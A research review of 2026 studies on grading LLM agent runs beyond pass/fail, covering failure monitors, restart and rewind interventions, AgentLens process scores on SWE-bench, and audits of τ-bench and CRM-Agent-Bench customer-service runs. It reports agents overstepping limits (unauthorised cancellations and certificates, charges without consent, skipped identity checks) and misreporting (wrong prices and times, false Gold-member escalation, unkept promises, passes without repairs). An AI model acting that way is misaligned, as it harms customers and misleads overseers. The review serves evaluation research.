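Nearly half of the runs that Lee's monitor would flag went on to succeed. Restarting them would sometimes turn a success into a failure. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a formula for the overall effect:

Change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Here p is the share of runs that would fail without an intervention, r is the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of would-be successes that it ruins. For a blind restart of Lee's flagged runs, p is 0.551. A fresh run would have a 49.4% chance of success, so r is 0.494 and d is 0.506. The formula gives 0.272 − 0.227, which is the same gain of 4.5 points.

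Vasudev and colleagues tested interventions in real runs of up to 15 actions. They trained a small language model to predict failure. Given one example from a failed recorded run and one from a successful one, it would rate the failed one as riskier about 94% of the time. During new runs, when the predicted risk was high, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and warned the agent that it was likely to fail. The system could intervene up to three times per run.

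Using the accurate predictor to intervene often made the agents perform worse. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require information from several sources, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to about 38%, and warnings were slightly more harmful. GLM-4.7 lost at most about four percentage points on the same questions. Interventions helped in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agents nearly always failed without them. Warnings there raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

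The formula explains the difference. In a trial of 50 household tasks, Qwen3-8B failed about 89% of the time. The interventions rescued about 12% of its failures and ruined about 56% of its successes, so they would help only if the agent failed in more than 82% of runs. On an easier benchmark, the same rates would substantially lower the agent's success rate. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction would add only 4 to 8 points with these methods, because the interventions rescue so few failing runs. However, undoing one action is a mild correction that may leave the original mistake in place.

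### Experiments with restarts and rewinds

A larger correction, such as restarting the run, can work if it comes at the right time. Shen and colleagues looked for steps where a fresh start, limited to the remaining steps, seemed at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. They found such a step in 30 of their 47 failed runs, at step 7 on average, and restarted the agent eight times for each of those runs. These 240 restarts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. The difference may be somewhat exaggerated because they chose steps where the estimate for continuing was low.

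Shen and colleagues also used the measured success rates to calculate the effect of different restart rules. Restarting at the chosen steps would raise expected success on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, assuming the rule never interrupted a run that was going to succeed. Restarting every run at step 10 would lower it to 37%. Restarting wherever a language model marked a mistake would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the newest models also marked mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. Measuring the useful signal took hundreds of continuations per run, so it is not yet practical for monitoring.

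Live monitoring has so far been poor at identifying runs that can't be recovered. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginning of a run and asked whether the run was already beyond recovery. Of the runs it flagged, 82% were, but it caught at most 28.8% of unrecoverable runs and flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no recovery. Giving it the task's requirements helped more than showing it the agent's behaviour alone, which suggests that a monitor needs information about what the agent is supposed to achieve.

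*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made detection easier by telling the agent when its work had failed a check. The system saves the agent's files and message history at each step. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier step, restore both, and continue with a note about what went wrong. The paper's benchmark, MettleBench, contains 82 engineering assignments with 5 to 12 ordered requirements each. After every submission, a program describes the first unmet requirement, and the run ends if the same requirement fails five times in a row.

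The table compares several of these experiments. The success rates are not comparable between rows on different tasks.

| Task and model | What triggers the intervention | Intervention | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | Predicted failure | Undo the last action | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | Predicted failure | Warn the agent | 5.8% | 8.6% |
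| Selected coding failures, Qwen3.6-27B | Measured chance of success | Restart | 26% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Failed check | Restart with notes | 78.7% | 70.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Agent's decision after failed checks | Rewind with notes | 78.7% | 83.1% |
| MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | Agent's decision after failed checks | Rewind with notes | 62.2% | 87.8% |

Restarts helped in the coding study but hurt on Terminal-Bench 2.0, probably because they came at different times. Shen and colleagues restarted early, when the agent had little progress to lose, whereas a restart after a failed check may discard a nearly finished solution. One MettleBench task required the agent to repair a software library and then catalogue a set of image files without changing six deliberately damaged ones. The agent that continued without restarting overwrote the damaged files and could not recreate them exactly.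 The restarting agent recovered the files but lost its repairs each time, and did not complete the task in 26 attempts. The agent with the rewind tool returned to the point just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs and met all ten requirements.

Zhuang and colleagues took 50 failed runs and continued two copies of each, one with a tool for rewinding to an earlier point and one without. They told both agents about the repeated failure and asked them to try a different approach. The agents recovered in 30% of the runs with the rewind tool and 8% without it. The design is close to the one Lee proposes, but it tests the ability to go back instead of a return to the canonical tools. It therefore shows that escaping a bad state can rescue a run, but not that low adherence created the bad state.

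A partial rewind can be worse than none. On MettleBench, the success rate was 62.2% without any rewinding. It was 43.9% when the system restored the message history but left the files changed, and 51.2% when it restored both but removed the notes about the failed attempt. Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on steps or computation, so part of the full system's advantage may come from doing more work.

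*Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) found that, after a late tool failure, returning to the start of the interrupted turn used about 20% less energy per successful goal than restarting the whole run. The advantage over simply resuming was too small to distinguish from variation between tasks.

The rewind in *AgentRewind* restores only files in the agent's workspace. It can't withdraw an email or reverse a change in an outside service. If an airline's agent had already refunded a customer, it would need to check the booking system before trying again, or it might refund her a second time.

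## Successful coding runs compared with other successful runs

A run that passes can contain the same retries and wrong turns as one that fails. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for such runs among successful attempts to fix software. Their method, AgentLens, compares each run with others that solved the same task. They call a run a Lucky Pass if it passes the tests but has a low process score.

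Researchers from Microsoft and the University of Illinois published the paper in May 2026 and have since revised it. They used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported by users and developers of open-source software. The agent edits the project's code, and the run succeeds if the edited code passes a set of tests. Eight models attempted 60 of these tasks in the same harness, OpenHands.

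AgentLens needs at least two passing runs to build a reference for a task. The main analysis covers 47 tasks and 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed. The two-run requirement alone can't explain why the other 13 tasks were dropped, because it would exclude at most one passing run per task, and 253 passing runs are missing from the analysis.

### From a log to a branching reference

AgentLens first labels each action with one of four stages: exploration (searching and reading), implementation (editing the program), verification (testing or checking an edit) and orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The same tool can belong to different stages. For example, reading a file counts as exploration before the agent edits that file and as verification afterward. Fixed rules assign the labels, so the method doesn't need a language model.

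To check the rules, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 actions. They reached a consensus on 192, and the rules matched the consensus label on 93.8% of these. Only eight of the 192 were edits, so this is a weak test of whether the rules recognise edits.

AgentLens then merges several passing runs of a task into one reference, called a prefix tree acceptor. Two actions count as equivalent if, for example, they edit the same function, read overlapping parts of a file, or run similar searches with different commands. Runs that begin with equivalent actions share a path, which branches where the runs differ. Each route through the tree is a known way to solve the task.

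In an invented example, one run finds a faulty function, reads it, edits it and runs the tests. Another run finds and reads the same function, but writes a short program to reproduce the bug before it edits anything. The merged reference has one path for finding and reading the function, then splits into two branches. If a third run finds and reads the function and then edits an unrelated file, AgentLens reports that it left the reference at its third action.

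Unlike Lee's canonical tool set, the merged reference keeps a minority route as a branch if one of the merged runs took it. It also records the order of actions and the parts of the program they affected. Sahoo and colleagues merged only five passing runs per task in the main experiments, so the reference can still miss a working solution.

### How a run gets its score

AgentLens compares a run with the reference in several ways. Coverage is the share of the reference's actions that the run matches, in any order. Alignment measures how well the run matches the closest path and gives credit for the right order. Coherence doesn't use the reference. It rewards moving forward through the stages and penalises going back or retrying blindly:

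coherence = forward moves / (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries / all transitions)

A move into orchestration counts as forward here, and staying in the same stage counts as neither forward nor backward. Suppose an agent explores, edits the program and runs the tests, which fail. It reruns them without changing anything, edits the program again, and runs the tests once more, which pass. Three of its four changes of stage are forward, and one of its five transitions is a blind retry, so its coherence is 3/4 × 4/5 = 0.60. Without the blind retry, coherence would rise only to 0.75, because returning to the code after a failed test counts as a backward move, even though a careful programmer would do the same.

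A run's tier depends on its quality score, which also includes stage completeness (how fully the run covers the stages of the work), workflow similarity (how closely its workflow resembles the reference), and 10 points for passing. A passing run is Ideal if it scores at least 70, Solid if it scores at least 47 but below 70, and Lucky if it scores below 47. This example uses invented inputs to show a run near the lower cutoff.

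| Component | Invented value | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests | Yes | 10 | 10.0 |
| Coherence | 0.30 | 25 | 7.5 |
| Stage completeness | 0.67 | 20 | 13.4 |
| Alignment | 30 out of 100 | 15 | 4.5 |
| Coverage and workflow similarity | 40 out of 100 and 0.40 | 30 together | 12.0 |
| Total | | 100 | 47.4 (Solid) |

If coherence were 0.25, the total would be about 46.1 and the run would be a Lucky Pass. If half of the run's stage changes go forward, only two more blind retries in 20 transitions, 10 instead of 8, would lower coherence from 0.30 to 0.25.

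### Five kinds of Lucky Pass

Of the 1,136 passing runs, 229 (20.2%) were Ideal, 785 (69.1%) were Solid and 122 (10.7%) were Lucky. Sahoo and colleagues used another set of fixed rules to sort the Lucky Passes into five categories.

| Category | Typical sign | Lucky Passes | Average steps | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | Short run with no testing | 19 (15.6%) | 3.2 | 34,000 |
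| Brute-force convergence | Repeated attempts until one works | 42 (34.4%) | 35.6 | 857,000 |
| Incomplete implementation | Apparently partial fix | 41 (33.6%) | 12.1 | 162,000 |
| Excessive exploration | Very long, unfocused search | 5 (4.1%) | 50.4 | 1,377,000 |
| Divergent but valid | Different approach from the reference | 15 (12.3%) | 15.5 | 233,000 |

These categories have little in common except a low score. In one case of excessive exploration, GPT-4.1 had to fix a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. It found the right file at step 2 and made a one-line fix at step 6. The tests passed at step 43, but the agent kept exploring for another 57 steps, repeatedly listing the same directories. The run used 2.6 million tokens, which was very wasteful, but it didn't succeed by luck, because the agent had made the right change and tested it.

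The name "Lucky Pass" fits the minimal runs better, since an agent that doesn't test its fix can't know whether it works. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 minimal runs. On one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, all six Lucky Passes were minimal, unverified runs by that model. Skipping the tests may be poor practice, but the model probably didn't get the fix right six times by luck.

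Incomplete implementations would be the most worrying category for a company that wants to use the code. Sahoo and colleagues explain them as partial fixes that passed because the tests didn't check the missing parts. However, the rules identify these runs mainly by their low coverage of the reference solution (16.7% on average), which a short run or an unusual solution can also have. Confirming that a fix is incomplete would require inspecting the code or writing further tests.

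Although the paper reports missing verification in 94.3% of Lucky Passes, 65 of the 122 runs (53%) contained at least some verification. The 94.3% figure presumably includes runs that skipped only some of the checks in the reference.

#### Passing without a repair

Some of the Lucky Passes may not deserve to count as passes. Five runs passed a task about a bug in Requests, a library for communicating with websites, with scores from 22 to 88. In the highest-scoring run, GPT-4o found the faulty line, fixed it, added a test for the bug and ran the relevant tests. GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 32, wrote a program to reproduce the bug but never changed the library. GPT-4.1, which scored 22, spent 34 steps reading and searching and made no edits.

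Tests written for a repair should fail without it, so either these tests didn't require the fix or the records of these runs are incomplete or wrong. The low scores are useful here because they draw attention to a suspicious result. The same task accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes, more than any other.

### Different rankings of the models

Ranking models by the average score of their passing runs gives a different order from ranking them by pass rate.

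| Model | Pass rate | Average score, passing runs | Lucky share of passes | Average score, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 67.4 | 1.0% | 66.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 66.2 | 0.5% | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 63.4 | 4.1% | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 59.2 | 7.6% | 47.8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 58.3 | 15.3% | 47.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 56.7 | 18.7% | 53.5 |
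| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 56.1 | 19.4% | 49.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 54.7 | 23.2% | 46.6 |

Every model changes position, though Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 only swap first and second place. GPT-4o moves from last to third, and Opus 4.6 falls from third to sixth. The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 is a single run out of 196, so its exact ratio to GPT-4.1's rate is unreliable. GPT-4.1's rate is still clearly higher, with 26 Lucky Passes in 112 runs.

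GPT-4o might rank highly because it solves only the easy tasks. Sahoo and colleagues checked this by comparing the models on only the 22 tasks that every model solved at least once, and the ranking stayed the same. When they averaged the scores of all runs, including failures, GPT-4o fell to fourth, behind Opus 4.6. That average favours models that pass more often, because each pass earns 10 points. Without those points, GPT-4o is third again. It is reasonable to conclude that GPT-4o works tidily, but it still fails almost two thirds of the time.

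Scoring runs by their similarity to the reference may also favour some models. The three Claude models produced 580 of the 1,136 passing runs, so their habits are probably well represented in the solutions that AgentLens merges. A run is never part of its own reference, but other runs by the same model can be. When Sahoo and colleagues excluded all of the tested model's runs, seven of the eight averages fell, by up to 3.8 points, and the ranking changed little. Their check still left Opus 4.5's runs in the reference for Sonnet 4.5, whereas Lee excluded the whole model family. Similarity within a family can't fully explain the ranking, since Opus 4.6 ranks low and GPT-4o ranks high.

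### How much the Lucky label shows

Sahoo and colleagues chose the cutoff of 47 using a separate pilot set of 278 runs. This cutoff is close to 46.4, the threshold they report as best for separating passing runs from failures. A Lucky Pass is therefore roughly a successful run that scores more like a failure. Some successes will fall below any such cutoff unless the score separates the two groups perfectly, so finding Lucky Passes doesn't by itself show that those agents worked badly.

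The separation is far from perfect. The researchers tested it with a related score that leaves out the 10 points for passing, since including them would have made the test circular. This score had an AUROC of 0.766, meaning that a randomly chosen passing run would score higher than a randomly chosen failure about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Comparing each run with its most similar passing run did slightly better, at 0.805. The researchers prefer the merged reference because it also shows where a run diverged and which steps were wasteful.

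The paper's significance tests are harder to interpret. None of the four components of this score significantly separated passes from failures on its own, even though their AUROCs were between 0.65 and 0.73. Differences of that size would be highly significant in a sample of 1,815 runs, so the tests probably used far fewer.

The bonus for passing also exaggerates the difference in process between successful and failed runs. Weighting each model's published averages by its number of runs gives a mean quality score of about 61 for passes and 42 for failures. The bonus accounts for 10 points of that 19-point difference.

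#### Valid solutions with low scores

The 15 Lucky Passes labelled "divergent but valid" are the clearest sign that a low score can result from an incomplete reference. In one, GPT-5.2-Codex fixed a bug in Sphinx, which generates software documentation. It found the relevant code, reproduced the bug, changed the order in which Sphinx applied its filters, and tested the result. This orderly 14-step run scored only 37 because its coverage was 11.3%.

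Such low coverage was partly unavoidable. The reference solution had 53 steps, and each step of a run can match only one of them. Even if all 14 of the agent's steps had matched, coverage would have been 26%. A concise solution can therefore lose points because the other agents took more steps.

Excluding these 15 runs reduces the Lucky share from 10.7% to 9.4%. This may not remove every legitimate alternative, because "divergent but valid" is the category for runs that fit none of the others. If an agent found an original solution but blindly retried a command on the way, its run would count as brute-force convergence. The sorting rules also include no check that the runs placed in "divergent but valid" are valid.

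The choice of reference runs also affects the share of Lucky Passes. When Sahoo and colleagues drew new sets of five passing runs and excluded the tested model's own runs, the share fell from 10.7% to 8.3%, or about 28 fewer Lucky Passes, with no change in the agents' behaviour. Lucky Passes can also become part of the reference for later runs, and removing them from the new references raised the share to 9.2%. The exact rate therefore depends on how AgentLens was set up, although the ordering of the models was fairly stable across these checks.

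#### Failed runs that resemble successful ones

AgentLens labels a failed run "Partial-fail" if it scores at least 47, and 54.9% of failures did. This standard is stricter than the one for a Solid pass, because a failure must earn all 47 points from its process, while a passing run receives 10 for the outcome and needs only 37 more. The 54.9% figure is surprising, since AgentLens also describes the failures' scores as peaking between 30 and 40 and dropping sharply above the cutoff.

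Sahoo and colleagues suggest that about half of the failures were recoverable, since the agent had a reasonable strategy and made one localised mistake. Unlike Shen and colleagues in their study of failed coding runs, they didn't resume the runs to check. A high score on a failed run does show that an agent can follow a familiar process and still produce the wrong patch.

### Graphs without a merged reference

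*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had already examined coding runs without comparing them with other solutions to the same task. Its method, Graphectory, represents a run as a graph in which each distinct action is a node and arrows show the order in which the agent acted. If the agent repeats an action, the arrows form a loop. A second type of arrow connects actions at different levels of the project, such as opening a folder and then a file inside it.

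Graphectory also divides the work into localisation (L, finding the faulty code), patching (P, changing it) and validation (V, checking the change). In one example, two models fixed the same Django bug. Devstral's run can be summarised as L₅P₅LPV, meaning five localisation actions, five patching actions, then one of each stage. It included a failed edit that the agent repeated. DeepSeek-V3's run was L₆P. The model made one edit and submitted it without testing.

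The standard for both runs is the plan in the agent's instructions, which is to find the fault, edit the code and test the fix. Devstral wasted some edits but followed the plan, whereas DeepSeek-V3 was quicker and didn't follow it. Reporting the two problems separately lets an evaluator decide which matters more. In a single quality score, the weights already determine that. Graders like these don't need a collection of successful solutions, but someone still has to specify what a good process looks like.

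Liu and colleagues analysed 4,000 runs of four models in two harnesses on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Successful runs nearly always ended in validation, while unsuccessful ones often ended during localisation or patching and tended to have more loops and longer paths. But each combination of model and harness attempted each task only once, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of this pattern. AgentLens reduces that problem by evaluating runs against others on the same task.

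Many successful runs were also inefficient. Agents reopened the same files, read overlapping sections of code, or searched the wrong folder before returning to the right one. But repetition wasn't always wasteful. Claude Sonnet 4 explored widely and tested its patches several times, and the graph measures differed little between its successful and failed runs. When the researchers inspected a sample by hand, they judged none of the repetition flagged during validation inefficient. A grader that penalised every loop would also penalise this kind of checking.

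*Graphectory Viewer* (2026) displays these graphs interactively and summarises how a collection of runs moves between stages. It also refers to a visual debugging tool called AgentLens, which appears unrelated to the scoring method by Sahoo and colleagues.

### Do Lucky Passes lead to later failures?

Neither study tests whether an agent that passes by a poor route is more likely to fail next time. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that process scores could help developers choose better training examples, since many training datasets include any run that passes. They propose training one copy of a model on high-scoring passing runs and another on the same number of randomly chosen passing runs, then testing both on new tasks, but they leave this experiment to future work.

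The closest evidence comes from an intervention by Liu and colleagues, who built a monitor that detects long loops, failed actions and departures from the plan. It usually warns the agent, but it can also block a step, such as submitting an untested patch. The researchers applied it to 86 cases in which an agent's process had remained poor over several attempts. The flagged problems disappeared in 94.1% of the monitored runs, partly because the monitor can block steps that break the plan. More importantly, the share of tasks solved rose by between 6.9% and 23.5%, depending on the model.

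This suggests that correcting a poor process can prevent some failures. It doesn't show that the successful runs among them were lucky, since the monitor may have helped mainly by giving agents information or another chance. The selected cases also had persistent problems, so a similar monitor might be less helpful, or even harmful, in runs that were going well.

In the AgentLens data, a model's Lucky share is only weakly related to how often it fails. Models with lower pass rates tended to have slightly higher Lucky shares, but the rank correlation between failure rate and Lucky share is only about 0.26 across the eight models. GPT-4o failed most often but had the third-lowest Lucky share. GPT-5.2-Codex had nearly twice GPT-4o's pass rate and almost five times its Lucky share.

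The dataset contains almost five runs per model and task on average, so researchers could check whether models with Lucky Passes failed more of their other attempts at the same task than models with Solid ones. They could also resume each Lucky Pass from several earlier steps. The agent had an untidy but dependable method if nearly all the continuations passed, and its original success depended on luck if most of them failed.

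## Successful customer-service runs checked against the rules

When an agent works under written rules, an evaluator can check a successful run against those rules without comparing it to other runs. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) did this in *Beyond Task Completion* for GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the customer-service tasks in τ-bench. They call a run a corrupt success if τ-bench gives it full marks even though the agent broke a rule, misinformed the customer or ignored the customer's wishes. Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task.

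### Breaches that leave the database unchanged

τ-bench covers retail and airline customer service. The 115 retail tasks take place in a simulated shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. It may cancel or modify a pending order only once, and it may exchange an item only for another version of the same product, such as a bottle in a different colour. The 50 airline tasks use 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, with 13 tools, six of which can make changes. The airline's rules are more complicated because baggage allowances, for example, depend on both the cabin and the customer's membership tier.

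The software enforces some of these rules. If the agent tries to charge a card that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. But when the agent books a flight, it has to work out how many bags the customer must pay for, and the tool accepts the number the agent enters. A wrong number changes the final database, so the run fails. If the agent merely tells the customer the wrong allowance, the database stays the same and the run can still pass.

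To make the database a fair test of the outcome, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined the tasks with low success rates for ambiguous instructions. This helps ensure that a competent agent reaches the expected result, but it doesn't show what the agent told the customer along the way.

### Four consistency checks and a gate

Cao and colleagues sort an agent's actions into reading data, changing data and communicating, then compare them with each other and with the rules. The examples below come from airline runs that τ-bench marked as successful.

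| Check | What the judge compares | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions and the rules | Mistral offered a $100 certificate to a customer who didn't qualify |
| Policy faithfulness | What the agent said about the rules and the rules themselves | Kimi described a 48-hour free cancellation period that doesn't exist |
| Execution consistency | What the agent said it did or would do and its tool calls | A customer agreed to a transfer, but GPT-5 never made it |
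| Data faithfulness | Facts and figures in the agent's messages and the tools' output | Kimi told a customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. |

Two further checks cover whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered the customer's questions. Each of the six checks gives a 1 or a 0, and the researchers multiply them by τ-bench's own result:

clean success = τ-bench success × policy compliance × policy faithfulness × execution consistency × data faithfulness × respect for wishes × questions answered

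A single zero makes the whole product zero, so the Kimi run with the wrong departure time counts as a failure even though the agent booked the right flight.

GPT-5 judged every run using the rules, the task's reference information and the full transcript, and it had to identify the turn in which each violation occurred. Each model attempted every task four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer.

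### How many successes were corrupt

GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of its retail runs, but only 58% of the runs were clean successes. The remaining 21 percentage points were corrupt successes, which make up about 27% of all its retail successes (21/79). The same calculation gives the other figures in the fourth column.

| Model and domain | Success | Clean success | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | Clean pass^4 |
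|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

The checks also change the ranking in retail, where Mistral beats Kimi on τ-bench's own score but Kimi has the higher rate of clean success. In the airline domain, Kimi is ahead on both measures.

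Pass^4 falls even more steeply. GPT-5 solved 58% of the retail tasks in all four runs, but only 24% cleanly all four times. It still had at least one clean success on 87% of the tasks, only slightly below its ordinary pass@4 of 92%. For most tasks, then, GPT-5 could follow the rules and satisfy the customer but didn't do so every time. Its mixed-outcome share, the measure of inconsistency used earlier for Toolathlon, rises from 37% to 72% when only clean successes count.

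### What happened in the corrupt successes

The most expensive mistake for a customer among the published cases occurred in a Mistral run. A customer wanted to upgrade his ticket from basic economy to economy. The agent estimated the new fare without looking it up and told him the upgrade would cost $69. He agreed, and the tool charged his gift card $209. The run passed because the reference solution included the same upgrade with the same payment method, so the final database matched the expected one.

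Cao and colleagues overstate this case in two ways. They write that the customer left believing he had paid $69, but their transcript shows the agent reported the $209 charge afterwards. They also say the agent invented its $131 figure for the old fare, but the $209 charge is exactly the new fare of $340 minus $131. Still, the customer never agreed to pay $209, and the rules require his explicit consent before a change.

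In one of GPT-5's runs, a customer complaining about a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member. When she asked to escalate the complaint, the agent transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member and suggested an exception, which would have been at the airline's expense. The grader required only that the agent retrieve her profile and leave the database unchanged. Lee's adherence score would not have detected the problem either, because the false claim was in the text that the agent passed to the transfer tool.

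Another run passed only because the conversation ended early. A simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a basic economy ticket that the rules didn't allow the agent to cancel. Mistral offered to cancel it anyway and give her a $100 certificate. It also told her about a flight on another date for an extra $20, though it had never searched for one. She accepted the cancellation, but her message also contained the marker that ends the conversation. Mistral had no turn left to cancel the ticket, so the database stayed unchanged and the run got full marks.

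### How serious the violations were

The gate treats every violation as equally disqualifying, a limitation that Cao and colleagues acknowledge. One Kimi run stopped counting as a success because the agent said that basic economy tickets can't be modified but didn't mention that passengers can change cabin. That omission could matter to some customers, but it counts as much as charging someone three times the agreed amount.

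An agent loses a success if it fails any of the six checks. If it passed each check 95% of the time and the checks were independent, it would lose about 26% of its successes, close to GPT-5's actual figure. A high corruption rate can therefore come from frequent failures on a few checks or occasional failures on many.

The researchers sorted the violations in all 131 corrupt airline successes, which allows a narrower rate. The last column counts only runs that violated policy compliance, the check that covers the agent's actions.

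| Model | Corrupt airline successes | Share of successes | With a policy compliance violation | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32 | 27% | 13 | 11% |
| Kimi | 36 | 38% | 14 | 15% |
| Mistral | 63 | 78% | 23 | 29% |

Only 50 of the 131 runs fall into the narrower group, and even these include some in which the agent made an improper offer or transferred a customer unnecessarily. The other 81 involved false statements, promises the agent didn't keep, or a failure to listen to the customer. These runs can still do harm, as the false Gold membership shows, but a company worried mainly about unauthorised actions should use the lower rates.

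Other audits confirm that the violation rate depends heavily on which rules are checked. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) used a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions, then called the same model separately to check runs against them. For the airline domain, this produced 68 rules about the agent's output and 36 about the order and combination of its steps. They found at least one violation in 48 (83%) of 58 τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had received full marks.

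Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions prohibit. It did this 449 times, in 128 of its 140 runs, though a customer would hardly notice. OpenAI's o4-mini skipped a required identity check seven times, which could let a stranger change someone's account. Counting violations without weighing them by severity would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet look far worse than o4-mini on these two rules.

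Checks written in code may find fewer problems. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, used such checks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the data an agent reads may contain an attacker's instructions, and reports that most of Qwen3-8B's successful runs broke no rule. The models and tasks differ from those in the other two audits, and so does what counts as a violation. For example, it is easier to check in code whether the user named the recipient of a payment than whether the agent described a cancellation policy fairly.

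### How far to trust the judge

GPT-5 judged all three models, including itself, and had by far the lowest corruption rate. It may have judged its own way of handling a conversation more leniently. The reversal between Kimi and Mistral doesn't depend on GPT-5 judging itself, so it is more reliable evidence than GPT-5's lead, although GPT-5 could still have favoured the style of one of those two models.

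To test the judge, the researchers read a random sample of 150 of its findings and agreed with 134 (89%). They also used a program to check another 238 findings in which the judge said the agent had taken an unnecessary or forbidden action. In 215 of these, the agent had made a call that was missing from the reference solution, which shows that the action was unexpected but not that it broke a rule.

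The researchers also read all 131 airline successes flagged as corrupt and judged only seven to be wrongly flagged. Removing those seven would lower GPT-5's airline corruption rate from 27% to 25%, Kimi's from 38% to about 35% and Mistral's from 78% to about 75%. Wrong flags therefore explain little of the result, at least for airline tasks. They didn't read all of the retail successes flagged as corrupt, which number nearly 500 if the study used all 115 retail tasks.

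None of these tests measures how many violations the judge missed. Measuring that would require reading runs the judge had passed, including roughly 165 successful airline runs. If the judge missed many violations, the true corruption rates are higher. If it missed more of GPT-5's violations than of the other models', GPT-5's lead is smaller than it looks.

The published case studies also contain inconsistent judgements. In the family emergency task, GPT-5 and Mistral both told the customer that she couldn't add travel insurance after booking. Cao and colleagues mark GPT-5's statement as correct and Mistral's as an invented restriction. In the same GPT-5 run, the customer agreed to a new booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent couldn't make the booking. Cao and colleagues blame the simulated customer for this, but they blame the model for the same thing in two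 of Mistral's runs.

These inconsistencies probably affect the breakdown of errors more than the overall rates. Mistral's two runs would still be corrupt without the disputed findings, because in one it invented a flight and in the other it gave the price for one passenger as the total for three. GPT-5's run would too, because the agent tried to transfer the customer after she had refused a transfer. But the researchers describe unfulfilled promises as a characteristic weakness of GPT-5, and some of those promises may have gone unfulfilled because the simulation ended.

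The runs were also short, with models averaging between 6.6 and 8.7 tool calls, so the results don't establish how often successes are corrupt in tasks that take hours or hundreds of steps. A longer conversation would give an agent more opportunities to misquote a price and to correct itself, but the gate doesn't count corrections, because a check fails if any statement in the run was false.

### Grading the reply in CRM-Agent-Bench

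*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) also measures how much a simple grader overstates success, but its grader checks only the agent's reply. The researchers work at Salesforce, which sells customer relationship management (CRM) software. Their benchmark has 555 tasks in nine business areas, including payments, travel and customer support. A conversation can last up to 30 turns, though the sixteen systems they tested averaged only about two to eight tool calls per task.

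Each task has its own list of checks. These may require the agent to call certain tools, supply the right arguments, follow a particular order, tell the customer something or leave the records in a specified state. Some tasks also prohibit certain calls or changes. An LLM judge checks the content of the reply, using the customer's instructions and the agent's messages, and a program performs all the other checks. A run counts as a "strict success" only if it passes every check.

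Banerjee and colleagues first graded only the replies, then added the other checks one group at a time to measure their effect. For four systems, grading only the reply overstated strict success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best system, scored 94.4% on replies and 83.6% on the full list. Adding the check for required tool calls changed 45 to 50 of the 555 tasks from passes to failures for each of the four systems, which accounts for most of the gap.

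The 94.4% is somewhat inflated, because 153 tasks have no requirement for the reply and pass automatically at that stage. On the other 402 tasks, Gemini's replies passed 92.3% of the time. The published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the 153 tasks.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to take a $15.50 payment, send a receipt, award loyalty points and log the transaction. It did all four correctly and told the customer she had earned 155 points. She then asked for timestamps and other details that the tools hadn't provided. The agent wrongly said it had made up the earlier results, and later repeated the whole checkout. The run passed the checks on the reply, the tool calls, their arguments and their order. Only the final records exposed the mistake, because they showed 310 points instead of 155. The LLM judge couldn't see the tool calls, and it also missed the contradiction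 in the agent's messages.

### Why the two gaps measure different things

τ-bench would probably have failed the duplicate payment without any help from the checks in *Beyond Task Completion*, because the final database was wrong. The two studies start from different definitions of apparent success, so the 11-point gap isn't a lower estimate of the corruption rate.

| | Cao and colleagues | Banerjee and colleagues |
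|---|---|---|
| Apparent success | The final database is correct and the messages contain the required information | The reply meets the task's requirements, if it has any |
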